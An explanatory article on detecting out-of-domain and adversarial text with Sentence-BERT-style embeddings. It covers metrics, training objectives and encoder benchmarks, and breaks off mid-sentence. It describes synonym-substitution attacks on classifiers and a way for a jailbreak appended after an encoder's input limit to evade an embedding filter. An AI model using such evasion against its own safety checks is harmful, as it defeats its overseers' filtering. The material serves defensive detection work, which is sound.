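# Detecting out-of-domain and adversarial text with sentence embeddings such as Sentence-BERT

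## What these detectors do and how they are judged

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. A neural network called an encoder computes the list, and its developers train it to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapted the language model BERT to produce such embeddings with little computation, and programmers now use them to search, group and compare texts in bulk. Detectors can also use embeddings to filter texts. A detector compares the embedding of an incoming text with those of a stock of ordinary texts, and flags the text if its embedding is too far from theirs. The aim is to catch out-of-domain text, whose source, topic or task the stock does not represent, and adversarial text, which somebody has written or edited to cause a system to make mistakes.

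### Three texts that a classifier can get wrong

Suppose a bank's chatbot uses an intent classifier to assign each message to one item on a fixed list of requests, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. The bank also uses a sentiment classifier to sort reviews of its products into positive and negative. A customer asks the chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. A reviewer replaces a few words of a complaint with near-synonyms so that the sentiment classifier will label it positive. Someone else sends the chatbot a jailbreak prompt, a message written to make a language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse.

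The intent classifier will assign the medical question one of the bank's labels, even though none of them fits. Most classifiers compute a raw score for every label and then apply softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. With three labels and raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first label gets about 94%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give it 94%, because softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores. A label that fits a text very badly can therefore still get high "confidence" if the others fit worse. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

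Banking requests show the same effect. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier without some banking intents, then tested it on messages with those intents. One message was about when a water bill was due. They masked the words it shared with a supported intent, leaving little more than "what day" and "my water". The classifier still labelled it a question about the bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84.

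The edited review is a different kind of failure because one of the two available labels is correct, and the classifier misses it because of what it has learned to rely on. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, studied such word-substitution attacks on several types of sentiment classifier. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, treat the attack as a sequence of replacements in which each word affects the influence of the others. An attacker who can see the classifier's output can keep swapping words after the label flips, until the wrong label scores well above the right one and no longer triggers a low-confidence warning.

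The intent classifier may well route the jailbreak prompt correctly by its own criteria, because the prompt is worded like a customer's question. The damage comes later, when a language model writes the reply. Nothing in a list of banking requests distinguishes a sincere question from a manipulative one.

A separate detector checks whether the system should handle a text at all, which the classifier was not trained to do. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check at Ryt Bank in Malaysia, whose assistant carries out real transfers. A guardrail screens each message for jailbreaks, other adversarial prompts and harmful or non-compliant requests, and only messages that pass go on to the intent classifier. The guardrail is a language model fine-tuned on labelled violations. An embedding detector can take its place without needing any examples of violations.

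A classifier can label supported queries accurately and still miss many unsupported ones. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a benchmark with 150 supported intents and 1,200 queries that match none of them. BERT labelled about 96% of the supported queries correctly, but no system in the comparison caught more than 66% of the unsupported ones. The system that reached 66% had extra unsupported queries in its training data.

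Newer models have changed these figures, but the gap remains for small classifiers. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, further training on the same benchmark. It classified 96.0% of supported queries correctly and caught 58.1% of unsupported ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a large language model given only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", caught 85.6% of unsupported queries but classified 89.2% of supported ones correctly. It also took a median of 981 milliseconds per message, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. A prompted language model is therefore a strong rival to an embedding detector. Much of the embedding detector's appeal is its speed and cost, because many sentence encoders are no larger than RoBERTa.

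### From text to flag

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. A pooling step, usually an average, then combines the token vectors into a single vector of fixed length, called the sentence embedding. A four-word question and a long complaint both become vectors of, say, 768 numbers, so they can be compared directly.

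The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

To compute the cosine similarity of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are.

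To decide what counts as far away, the detector needs a reference set, a collection of ordinary, in-domain texts. For the bank this might be several thousand past messages that the chatbot handled properly. The detector stores their embeddings and gives every new text an outlier score, which is higher the less the text resembles the reference set. One simple score is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the closest reference text, and there are more refined formulas that take account of how the reference embeddings spread. If a message about a stolen card has a closest neighbour at 0.9, its score is 0.1. If the nearest thing to the medical question is a query about health insurance at 0.4, its score is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector lets the card message through and flags the medical question. (These numbers are invented.)

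Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, write this design as *f*(*x*) = *d*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the text *x* into a representation and *d* turns the representation into a score. Because the two parts are separate, a developer can replace the encoder and keep the scoring formula, or the reverse. The developer can also add new texts to the reference set without retraining the classifier that the detector protects.

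Designers choose separately how the system handles a flagged text. It can reject the text with a stock reply, or refer it to a human or to a slower and more capable model. Larson and colleagues paid more attention to missed queries than to false alarms because a missed query gets a completely wrong answer, whereas after a false alarm the chatbot only asks the customer to try again or explains what it can do. That ranking depends on the fallback being a polite reply and would not hold for a filter that locks accounts.

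A developer can set the false-alarm rate using only ordinary texts, by scoring some that are not in the reference set and placing the threshold so that, say, 2% of them score above it. Estimating how many attacks will score above the threshold requires a sample of attacks, and the estimate holds only for attacks like those in the sample.

### Two measures, and a trap

Researchers mostly report two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of texts rightly flagged against the share of ordinary texts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen text the detector should catch has a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen ordinary text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

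Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUROC to measure how well a classifier's low confidence identifies out-of-domain text. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews had an average confidence of 62% on product reviews (the minimum with two labels is 50%), and the AUROC was 0.95. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61. Confidence is therefore useful in some settings and nearly useless in others, and an embedding detector has to outperform it to be worth using.

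AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of ordinary texts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the texts it should catch. Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ widely in FPR@95. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that learns from safe prompts alone. One version had an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, and another had 0.968 on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Their FPR@95 was 2.0% on OffensEval and 15.8%, about eight times as high, on AdvBench.

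Papers disagree about which class counts as positive, which makes FPR@95 easy to misread. Ganguly and colleagues treat the harmful text as positive, as in the definition above. Lang and colleagues report that work on out-of-domain detection usually treats the ordinary text as positive. Under that convention, FPR@95 is the share of out-of-domain texts that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

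The choice of positive class can greatly change the FPR@95 of the same detector. Suppose a detector scores 100 ordinary texts and 100 attacks, with 90 attacks scoring above every ordinary text and the other 10 below all of them. If attacks are the positive class, catching 95 of them requires a threshold below every ordinary text's score, so the detector flags every ordinary text and FPR@95 is 100%. If ordinary texts are the positive class, the detector accepts 95 of them and misses the 10 low-scoring attacks, so FPR@95 is 10%. AUROC is 0.90 either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged. FPR@95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both treat the same class as positive.

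### When attacks are rare

Neither measure depends on how common attacks are, but the share of flagged texts that are attacks does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 texts, 100 of which are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 ordinary texts, it raises 198 false alarms, and only 95 of the 293 flagged texts, or 32%, are attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, it raises 1,584 false alarms, and under 6% of the flagged texts are attacks. T3's false-alarm rates on OffensEval and AdvBench were close to these two rates.

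If the mix were balanced, with 5,000 attacks and 5,000 ordinary texts, the detector would catch 4,750 attacks. At a 2% false-alarm rate it would also raise 100 false alarms, so 98% of its flags would be correct. Even at a 16% rate, 86% would be correct. A detector can therefore look ready for use on a balanced benchmark although most of its alarms in service would be false. If attacks are rarer still, at 10 in 10,000 texts, only about one in twenty flags would be correct at the 2% rate.

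For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the mix into account (precision is the share of flags that are right). But that figure holds only for the mix in the test data. A bank that knows roughly how many attacks it receives would do better to repeat the arithmetic above with its own numbers. Whether 198 false alarms are too many depends on what follows a flag. They may be tolerable if each one leads to a request to rephrase, but probably not if each one blocks a payment.

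### The inference from unusual to distant

Using embedding distance to detect attacks assumes that adversarial text is unusual and that unusual text has an embedding far from those of ordinary text. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts "must deviate" from the regularities of natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, and that legitimate prompts, though varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of the embedding space. If both claims hold, a defender needs no catalogue of attacks, and a detector could catch attacks invented after it was built.

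A text can be unusual in its topic, its wording or its purpose. The medical question is unusual for a bank in its topic, which an embedding of meaning should capture. The doctored review is on an ordinary topic and differs only in its choice of words. Mozes and colleagues found that the replacement words differ in frequency from the words they replace, so the edit leaves a trace. But the attacker chose near-synonyms to keep the meaning, and an encoder trained to place similar meanings together may well erase that trace. A jailbreak prompt may be oddly worded, or it may be fluent prose with an unusual purpose. Ganguly and colleagues call such prompts out-of-distribution "by definition", but a definition cannot guarantee where the encoder will place them.

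The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that ordinary text stays close to the reference set. Harmless customers also send unusual text, such as a message in dialect or a question about a product launched last week. If one text in a hundred is an attack, a few such customers in every hundred are enough to make most of the flags wrong.

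## How Sentence-BERT turns a text into a vector

Whether an unusual text's vector is far from those of ordinary texts depends on the encoder, and many encoders in use today follow the design of Sentence-BERT. Reimers and Gurevych built it to reduce the computation needed to compare sentences. BERT already gave accurate similarity scores, but only for two sentences at a time. A program joined them with a separator and ran the network on the pair, so every word in one sentence could influence how the network processed the other. This arrangement, called a cross-encoder, outputs a score for the pair but no vector for either sentence, so the program has to run the network on the full pair again each time it compares a sentence with a new one.

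A collection of *n* sentences contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 49,995,000 for 10,000 sentences. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that BERT would need about 65 hours on one graphics processor to find the closest pair among them. Sentence-BERT embeds each sentence separately, so the network runs once per sentence rather than once per pair. Computing 10,000 embeddings took about 5 seconds, and comparing them all by cosine similarity took about 0.01 seconds more.

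The same problem arises each time a detector receives a message. At the speed implied by the 65-hour figure, about 214 pairs per second, a cross-encoder would need 23 seconds to compare one message with 5,000 reference texts. A detector that uses embeddings computes the 5,000 reference vectors once and stores them. Each new message then requires one run of the network and some fast arithmetic.

### Tokens, layers and pooling

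Sentence-BERT gives each token of a text a starting vector and passes the vectors through transformer layers, 12 in the base version and 24 in the large one. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of all the tokens in the text. The word "card" therefore gets different vectors in "I lost my card" and "I sent her a birthday card".

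Pooling can combine the last layer's token vectors in several ways. Suppose a text has three tokens whose final vectors are (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4). Mean pooling, Sentence-BERT's default, averages each coordinate and gives (2, 2). Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate and gives (3, 4). First-token pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start of every input, here (1, 0).

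Researchers had already been pooling BERT's output in these ways without further training, but nothing in BERT's original training made the resulting vectors suitable for comparison. Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda (2021) explain in *DefSent* that BERT was trained on two tasks. In one, it predicted masked words. In the other, it used the first marker's vector to predict whether two sentences were consecutive in the original document. Neither task rewarded the network for giving two paraphrases similar vectors.

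Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They ran two copies of the network side by side, one for each sentence of a pair, and kept the copies' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) identical. Researchers call this a Siamese network. Each copy receives only its own sentence, and the two vectors are combined only in the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. A sentence therefore gets the same vector whichever copy processes it and whatever sentence it is paired with, so one copy is enough after training.

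### Three training objectives

The choice of loss function depends on the labels in the training data. For pairs with category labels, Reimers and Gurevych used a classification objective:

*o* = softmax(*W*ₜ(*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|))

*u* and *v* are the embeddings of the two sentences, with *n* entries each, and |*u* − *v*| is the list of absolute differences between their entries. The brackets mean that *u*, *v* and |*u* − *v*| are joined into one list of 3*n* numbers. *W*ₜ is a matrix of trainable weights that converts this list into one score per label, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

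The labels come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A woman is paying for groceries" entails "A woman is buying something", contradicts "The woman is asleep at home", and is neutral towards "The woman is in a hurry". The labels don't specify how far apart *u* and *v* should be, but training can lower the loss by making them differ little for entailing pairs and a lot for contradictory pairs, because the classification layer can then predict the label from |*u* − *v*|. Training can therefore move the vectors of two sentences about the same scene apart if the sentences contradict each other. After training, the developer discards *W*ₜ and compares *u* and *v* by cosine similarity.

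The regression objective trains the cosine directly on sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The loss is the squared error (cos(*u*, *v*) − *y*)², where *y* is the human rating, rescaled to fit the range of a cosine. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 becomes 0.8. If the pair's current cosine is 0.5, the loss is 0.09 and training turns the two vectors towards each other. If the cosine is 0.95, training turns them slightly apart.

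The triplet objective needs no ratings, only an anchor sentence *a*, a positive *p* that should be close to it, and a negative *n* that should be further away:

max(‖*s*ₐ − *s*ₚ‖ − ‖*s*ₐ − *s*ₙ‖ + ε, 0)

Each *s* is an embedding, the double bars denote Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and the margin ε is 1. If the positive is at distance 2 from the anchor and the negative is at 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative further away. Once the negative is at least 1 further from the anchor than the positive is, the loss is 0 and the triplet no longer affects training.

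Reimers and Gurevych applied the triplet objective to about 1.8 million triplets from Wikipedia, in which the anchor and the positive came from the same section of an article and the negative came from another section. On articles unseen in training, the base version of Sentence-BERT placed the positive closer to the anchor than the negative in 80% of triplets, compared with 74% for an earlier network. The training examples determine what counts as similar, so "similar" here means "from the same section", which is a different relation from entailment.

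### Training data and results

The main Sentence-BERT models were trained with the classification objective on two collections of labelled sentence pairs, SNLI (570,000 pairs) and MultiNLI (430,000 pairs from several genres of speech and writing). Because the network started from BERT's weights, one pass through the data was enough, and training took less than 20 minutes.

Reimers and Gurevych then tested the embeddings on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, without training on any of those ratings. They ranked the pairs once by cosine similarity and once by human rating, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings and multiplied it by 100. A score of 100 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

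| Sentence vector | Average over seven sets |
|---|---|
| BERT, first-token vector | 29.19 |
| BERT, average of token vectors | 54.81 |
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 61.32 |
| InferSent | 65.01 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.22 |
| SBERT-NLI-base | 74.89 |
| SBERT-NLI-large | 76.55 |

GloVe, an older method, gives each word the same vector in every context. Averaging GloVe vectors worked better than averaging the output of the much larger BERT, although BERT's averages did well as input to a trained classifier. Fine-tuning raised the score of the averaged BERT vectors by 20 points. The pretrained weights mattered too. InferSent is also a Siamese network trained on inference pairs, but it started from random weights and had a simpler architecture, and it scored about 10 points lower than SBERT-NLI-base.

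On SICK-R, one of the seven sets, the Universal Sentence Encoder outscored SBERT-NLI-base, 76.69 to 72.91. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that the Universal Sentence Encoder's more varied training data, which included news, question-and-answer pages and forums, suited that set better.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the cosine similarities. An encoder that gave every pair a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 could still score 100 if it ranked the pairs correctly. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't help a developer choose a detector's threshold.

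Another drawback of relying on inference data is that few languages have large collections of it. Tsukagoshi and colleagues instead trained BERT on dictionary definitions, having it predict the defined word from the pooled vector. With about 5% as much training data, the base version averaged 74.14 on the same seven sets, almost equal to SBERT-NLI-base.

### Which parts of the design matter

Reimers and Gurevych tested different versions of the design on the development set of the STS benchmark, averaging scores over ten training runs. The score was 66.04 when the classification layer used only *u* and *v*. Adding |*u* − *v*| raised it to 80.78.

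The difference term |*u* − *v*| matters so much because each of its entries depends on both vectors. With only *u* and *v* as input, the score for each label is a weighted sum of the entries of *u* plus a weighted sum of the entries of *v*. No term in that sum depends on both vectors, so the layer cannot detect whether they are close.

The difference term alone scored only 69.78, probably because |*u* − *v*| stays the same when the two sentences swap places, whereas entailment has a direction. "She bought bread" entails "She bought food", but not the reverse. Adding the entry-by-entry product of *u* and *v* to the combination of *u*, *v* and |*u* − *v*|, as InferSent and the Universal Sentence Encoder do, lowered the score slightly to 80.44.

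Pooling made little difference with the classification objective, where the mean scored 80.78, the first token 79.80 and the maximum 79.07. With the regression objective, trained on the benchmark's own ratings, the mean scored 87.44 and the first token 86.62, but the maximum fell to 69.92. The first-token vector was the worst choice before fine-tuning and came close to the mean afterward, so its poor result in the table reflects BERT's original training. A developer who reuses a trained encoder should keep the pooling method it was trained with.

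Encoding sentences separately can lower accuracy, depending on the training data. When Reimers and Gurevych trained the base versions of both designs on the STS benchmark alone, the two scored about the same on its test portion, with 84.30 for the cross-encoder and 84.67 for Sentence-BERT. With inference data added, the cross-encoder scored 88.33 and Sentence-BERT 85.35. The claim in the paper's abstract that Sentence-BERT maintains BERT's accuracy therefore holds for the first training recipe but not the second, where Sentence-BERT scored about 3 points lower.

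Search systems get some of that accuracy back by using both designs. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how embeddings first produce a short list from a large collection, and a slower model then rescores the list. A detector could do the same by passing only borderline messages to a cross-encoder.

### Cosine similarity and straight-line distance

Some detectors measure the angle between embeddings and others measure straight-line distance. The two agree if every vector has length 1, which a program can ensure by dividing each vector by its own length. For unit vectors *x* and *y*, expanding the square gives

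‖*x* − *y*‖² = ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2(*x* · *y*) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(*x*, *y*) = 2(1 − cos(*x*, *y*))

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.96. Dividing each by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). These differ by 0.2 in each position, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2(1 − 0.96).

The Sentence Transformers library grew out of the Sentence-BERT work. Its documentation page *Computing Embeddings* compares three sentences using a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. "The weather is lovely today." and "It's so sunny outside!" have a cosine similarity of 0.67, while their similarities to "He drove to the stadium." are 0.10 and 0.14, respectively. If the vectors have unit length, the Euclidean distance between the two weather sentences is 0.82, and the stadium sentence is more than 1.3 from either.

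Among unit vectors, Euclidean distance falls as cosine similarity rises, so both measures give the same nearest neighbours. If the vectors are not scaled to unit length, the nearest neighbours can differ. For example, (1, 0) points in the same direction as (3, 0) but is closer in Euclidean distance to (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. Reimers and Gurevych found that replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance left their results roughly the same.

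### Encoders since 2019

The main change since 2019 is in the training data and the loss. Most newer encoders learn from large sets of matching pairs, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation, with no labels for non-matching ones. A contrastive loss creates the non-matches by comparing each text with the partners of all the other texts in the same batch. If *s*ᵢₖ is the cosine between text *i* and partner *k*, the loss for text *i* is

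−log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/τ) )

The fraction is a softmax over candidate partners, and training raises the right partner's share. Dividing the cosines by a constant τ, the temperature, magnifies small gaps between them. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a τ of 0.05, which multiplies every cosine by 20. Suppose the right partner has a cosine of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.2. With the multiplier, the right partner gets 98% of the total and the loss is nearly 0. Without it, the share would be 42%, and training would keep pushing the wrong partners away even though the right one already ranks first.

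Larger batches make the exercise harder, because each text has more wrong partners. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes training with batches of 1,024 triplets. The model has to distinguish each text's partner from the partners of the 1,023 other texts and from a "hard negative", a wrong answer chosen because it resembles the right one. The 2019 models trained on 16 pairs at a time and never compared a sentence with those in other pairs.

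Wada and colleagues tested several later encoders on the same seven similarity sets that Reimers and Gurevych used. Averaging their results gives 78.9 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 81.6 for SimCSE (an early contrastive encoder), 83.5 for BGE-base, and 84.8 for LLM2Vec, which adapts a language model with 8 billion parameters. SBERT-NLI-base averaged 74.89 in 2019. The gains of about 9 points for BGE-base and 10 for LLM2Vec are too large to dismiss, though a one-point difference may mean nothing because different teams computed the old and new figures.

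The highest scores cost far more computing time. Wada and colleagues timed four of the encoders on one of the similarity sets, with and without a graphics processor:

| Encoder | Average over seven sets | Seconds with graphics processor | Seconds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors of Wada and colleagues | 76.2 | – | 0.4 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 78.9 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| GTE-base | 82.4 | 3.4 | 52.7 |
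| LLM2Vec | 84.8 | 30.3 | over 10,000 |

GTE-base was trained partly on similarity data, which may inflate its score. Wada and colleagues extracted one fixed vector per word from GTE-base and refined the vectors until their averages reproduced its similarity scores. These static vectors are as simple to use as GloVe and need no transformer to embed a new text, yet they surprisingly match or slightly beat the original Sentence-BERT.

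Similarity sets test only one use of embeddings. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) also tests retrieval, clustering, classification and other tasks. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) counts 41 datasets in the benchmark's current English version, only nine of which measure sentence similarity. Wada and colleagues found that SimCSE averaged 48.9 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averaged 56.3 on an earlier version with 56 datasets, although SimCSE scored higher on the similarity sets. Baidya also found that encoders trained for sentence similarity did badly at retrieval, and concluded that the training objective mattered more than model size.

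Three families illustrate the present range:

- E5 encoders expect a label in front of each text. The multilingual version takes "query: " before a search query and "passage: " before a document. A detector that uses different labels for its reference texts and its incoming messages introduces a difference that has nothing to do with the messages themselves.
- BGE-M3 can output a single vector, a set of weights for individual words, or one vector per token. Baidya reports that this versatility costs it some accuracy when a program uses only the single vector.
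- Qwen3-Embedding comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and accepts instructions about the task. According to Qwen, the largest version ranked first on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard on 5 June 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried the smallest version that month, got vectors of 1,024 numbers.

Developers build some encoders, such as Qwen3-Embedding, from text-generating language models. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) describes the usual method as contrastive training plus training on instructions, often with pooling over the model's internal vectors. In an unmodified generator, each token's vector can reflect only that token and those before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Some of these encoders use that vector as the embedding.

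Developers also use large encoders to train small ones. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), which has 677 million parameters, was trained partly to imitate the embeddings of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder. The company reports that it scores 71.7 on the English MTEB. The same method can extend an encoder to new languages. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) describes an older library model, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, that was trained to give both an English sentence and its translation the vector that an English encoder had given the English sentence.

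Independent tests that run all models through the same program are more useful than the developers' own figures. Frank and Afli (2026) compared nine encoders on 13 multilingual datasets in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*. Before any texts were rewritten, Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 64.4, BGE-M3 63.0, a large multilingual E5 model 61.7 and paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2 55.5.

On 19 English datasets, the gap between old and new encoders was smaller. Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 72.8, while all-MPNet-base-v2, a compact model from the Sentence Transformers library, averaged 67.1. An E5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged only 67.3. On Banking77, where customer queries to a bank are sorted by intent, all-MPNet-base-v2 scored 92.2 and the larger F2LLM-v2-4B, one of the strongest models in the comparison, scored 92.3. These scores measure classification and do not show how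 well either encoder separates banking messages from other text.

Many of these encoders run through the Sentence Transformers library. Reimers and Gurevych's laboratory at TU Darmstadt formally handed the library over to the company Hugging Face in October 2025 (TU Darmstadt, *UKP Lab transfers maintenance and further development of Sentence Transformers*, 2025). Tom Aarsen of Hugging Face has maintained it since late 2023 and still leads the work. The release *sentence-transformers 6.3.0* (Reimers and Aarsen, 11 November 2026) also includes cross-encoders, so a developer can get both designs from the same package.

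### Text beyond the input limit

A transformer's computing time and memory use grow with the square of the text's length, so every encoder has an input limit. According to Sentence Transformers, a common limit for BERT-style models is 512 tokens, or about 300 to 400 English words. The limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is 256 tokens. Answering paulmoonraker's question in *max model size / max seq length*, Aarsen confirmed that the limit for all-mpnet-base-v2 is 384 tokens, even though another value in its files is set to 512.

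The library deletes everything past the limit and computes the embedding from what remains. A user complained in Hugging Face's discussion thread *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json* that this happens without any message, and proposed raising the limit of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 512. Aarsen replied with a test of retrieval quality on a collection of long documents about COVID-19, where a perfect score is 1. The encoder scored 0.461 at 512 tokens and 0.472 at 256, and its best score was 0.597 at 32. Quality dropped sharply only at 8 tokens, where it scored 0.252.

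Aarsen's explanation is that the encoder had trained mostly on short texts and did not generalise to longer ones. Scientific documents also usually state their topic in the opening words, which may be another factor. A short extract can be enough to identify a document's subject, but it may not be enough for a security filter, because the part that matters may be anywhere in the text.

Suppose a customer's polite question fills the first 256 tokens of a message and a jailbreak prompt follows. An encoder with a 256-token limit gives this message the same vector as the question alone, so the outlier score is also the same. The language model that writes the reply still receives the whole message. An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the embedding space and needs to know only that the filter cuts off text that the language model receives.

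A developer can split long messages into overlapping pieces, embed each piece and flag the message if any piece scores above the threshold. Baidya describes this as standard in search systems, and found that retrieval quality collapsed for pieces shorter than about 16 tokens. In a detector, splitting also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each ordinary piece has a 2% chance of causing one, and the errors are independent, a message of ten pieces has an 18% chance of at least one. So the developer has to set the threshold using whole messages rather than single pieces.

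Encoders with longer input limits avoid this truncation. Jina AI's, for example, accepts about 32,000 tokens. But one vector must then represent the entire text, and with mean pooling, a 20-token instruction in a 2,000-token message contributes only 1% of the token vectors being averaged. Attention lets those 20 tokens change the other tokens' vectors, so their influence may exceed 1%, but the training objectives don't guarantee this.

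## What closeness between two embeddings means

A detector treats closeness between embeddings as a sign that a new text resembles the reference texts. Texts can resemble each other in topic, wording, meaning, or what happens when a system acts on them, and two texts that are alike in one of these respects can differ in another. The table takes the example of a bank that blocks cards after a theft and compares four messages with the request "Please block my card".

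| Message | Same topic | Many shared words | Same meaning | Same consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you stop all payments on my debit card?" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Please don't block my card" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Someone has stolen my wallet" | partly | no | no | yes |
| "What does a replacement card cost?" | yes | no | no | no |

The last column matters most for a security filter, but cosine similarity combines all these kinds of resemblance into one number. The human ratings that researchers use to test encoders also mix them. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the rating scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. Two sentences get 0.2 if they share a topic and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important way. Cao argues that the scale mostly measures topic and has no clear place for a pair such as "The horse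 is white" and "The horse is not white". An encoder can therefore match the ratings well while giving little weight to "not".

Developers can train an encoder on a stricter kind of similarity, but what it learns may not carry over to new topics. Reimers and Gurevych trained and tested models on 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When training and test pairs covered the same topics, the base version of Sentence-BERT reached a rank correlation (multiplied by 100) of 74.13 with the human ratings, and a BERT cross-encoder reached 74.84. When the test pairs came from a topic left out of training, Sentence-BERT fell to 50.65 and the cross-encoder to 57.23.

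### Paraphrases, related sentences and unrelated sentences

*The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2023) compares five encoders to find out which kinds of resemblance cosine similarity reflects. It tests Sentence-BERT, InferSent, the Universal Sentence Encoder, LASER (a multilingual encoder) and Doc2Vec (a method from 2014).

They took sentence pairs from three collections in which people had marked each pair as a paraphrase or not. One holds questions from the website Quora, and another, MRPC, holds sentences from news articles. The third, PAWS, holds Wikipedia sentences whose pairs share most of their words even when they mean different things, as "Ana sold Ben the car" and "Ben sold Ana the car" do. The researchers also made unrelated pairs by combining sentences on different topics. These are the average cosine similarities for Sentence-BERT:

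| Collection | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases in the collection | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| MRPC | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| PAWS | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

On Quora, average similarity rises by 0.53 from unrelated pairs to related questions with different meanings, and by another 0.31 from those to paraphrases. Shared topic therefore raises the score more than equivalent meaning does, though both raise it. On PAWS, where paraphrases and non-paraphrases alike share their topic and most of their words, the gap between the two shrinks to 0.01. LASER had the widest gap of any encoder, at only 0.03, and Doc2Vec scored non-paraphrases higher on average than paraphrases.

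The similarity scale also differs between encoders. InferSent gave unrelated Quora questions an average similarity of 0.58, about the same as Sentence-BERT gave related ones. In Cao's tests, E5 encoders gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 to pairs that people had rated 0 to 0.2. A similarity of 0.6 can mean a related topic with one encoder and no relation with another, so a developer who changes the encoder has to set the detector's threshold again.

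### Synonyms, antonyms and word order

For their other tests, Mahajan and colleagues took 3,500 sentences from the three collections and edited them automatically. They first replaced one, two or three verbs or adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word relations. Sentence-BERT gave these average similarities between the original and edited sentences:

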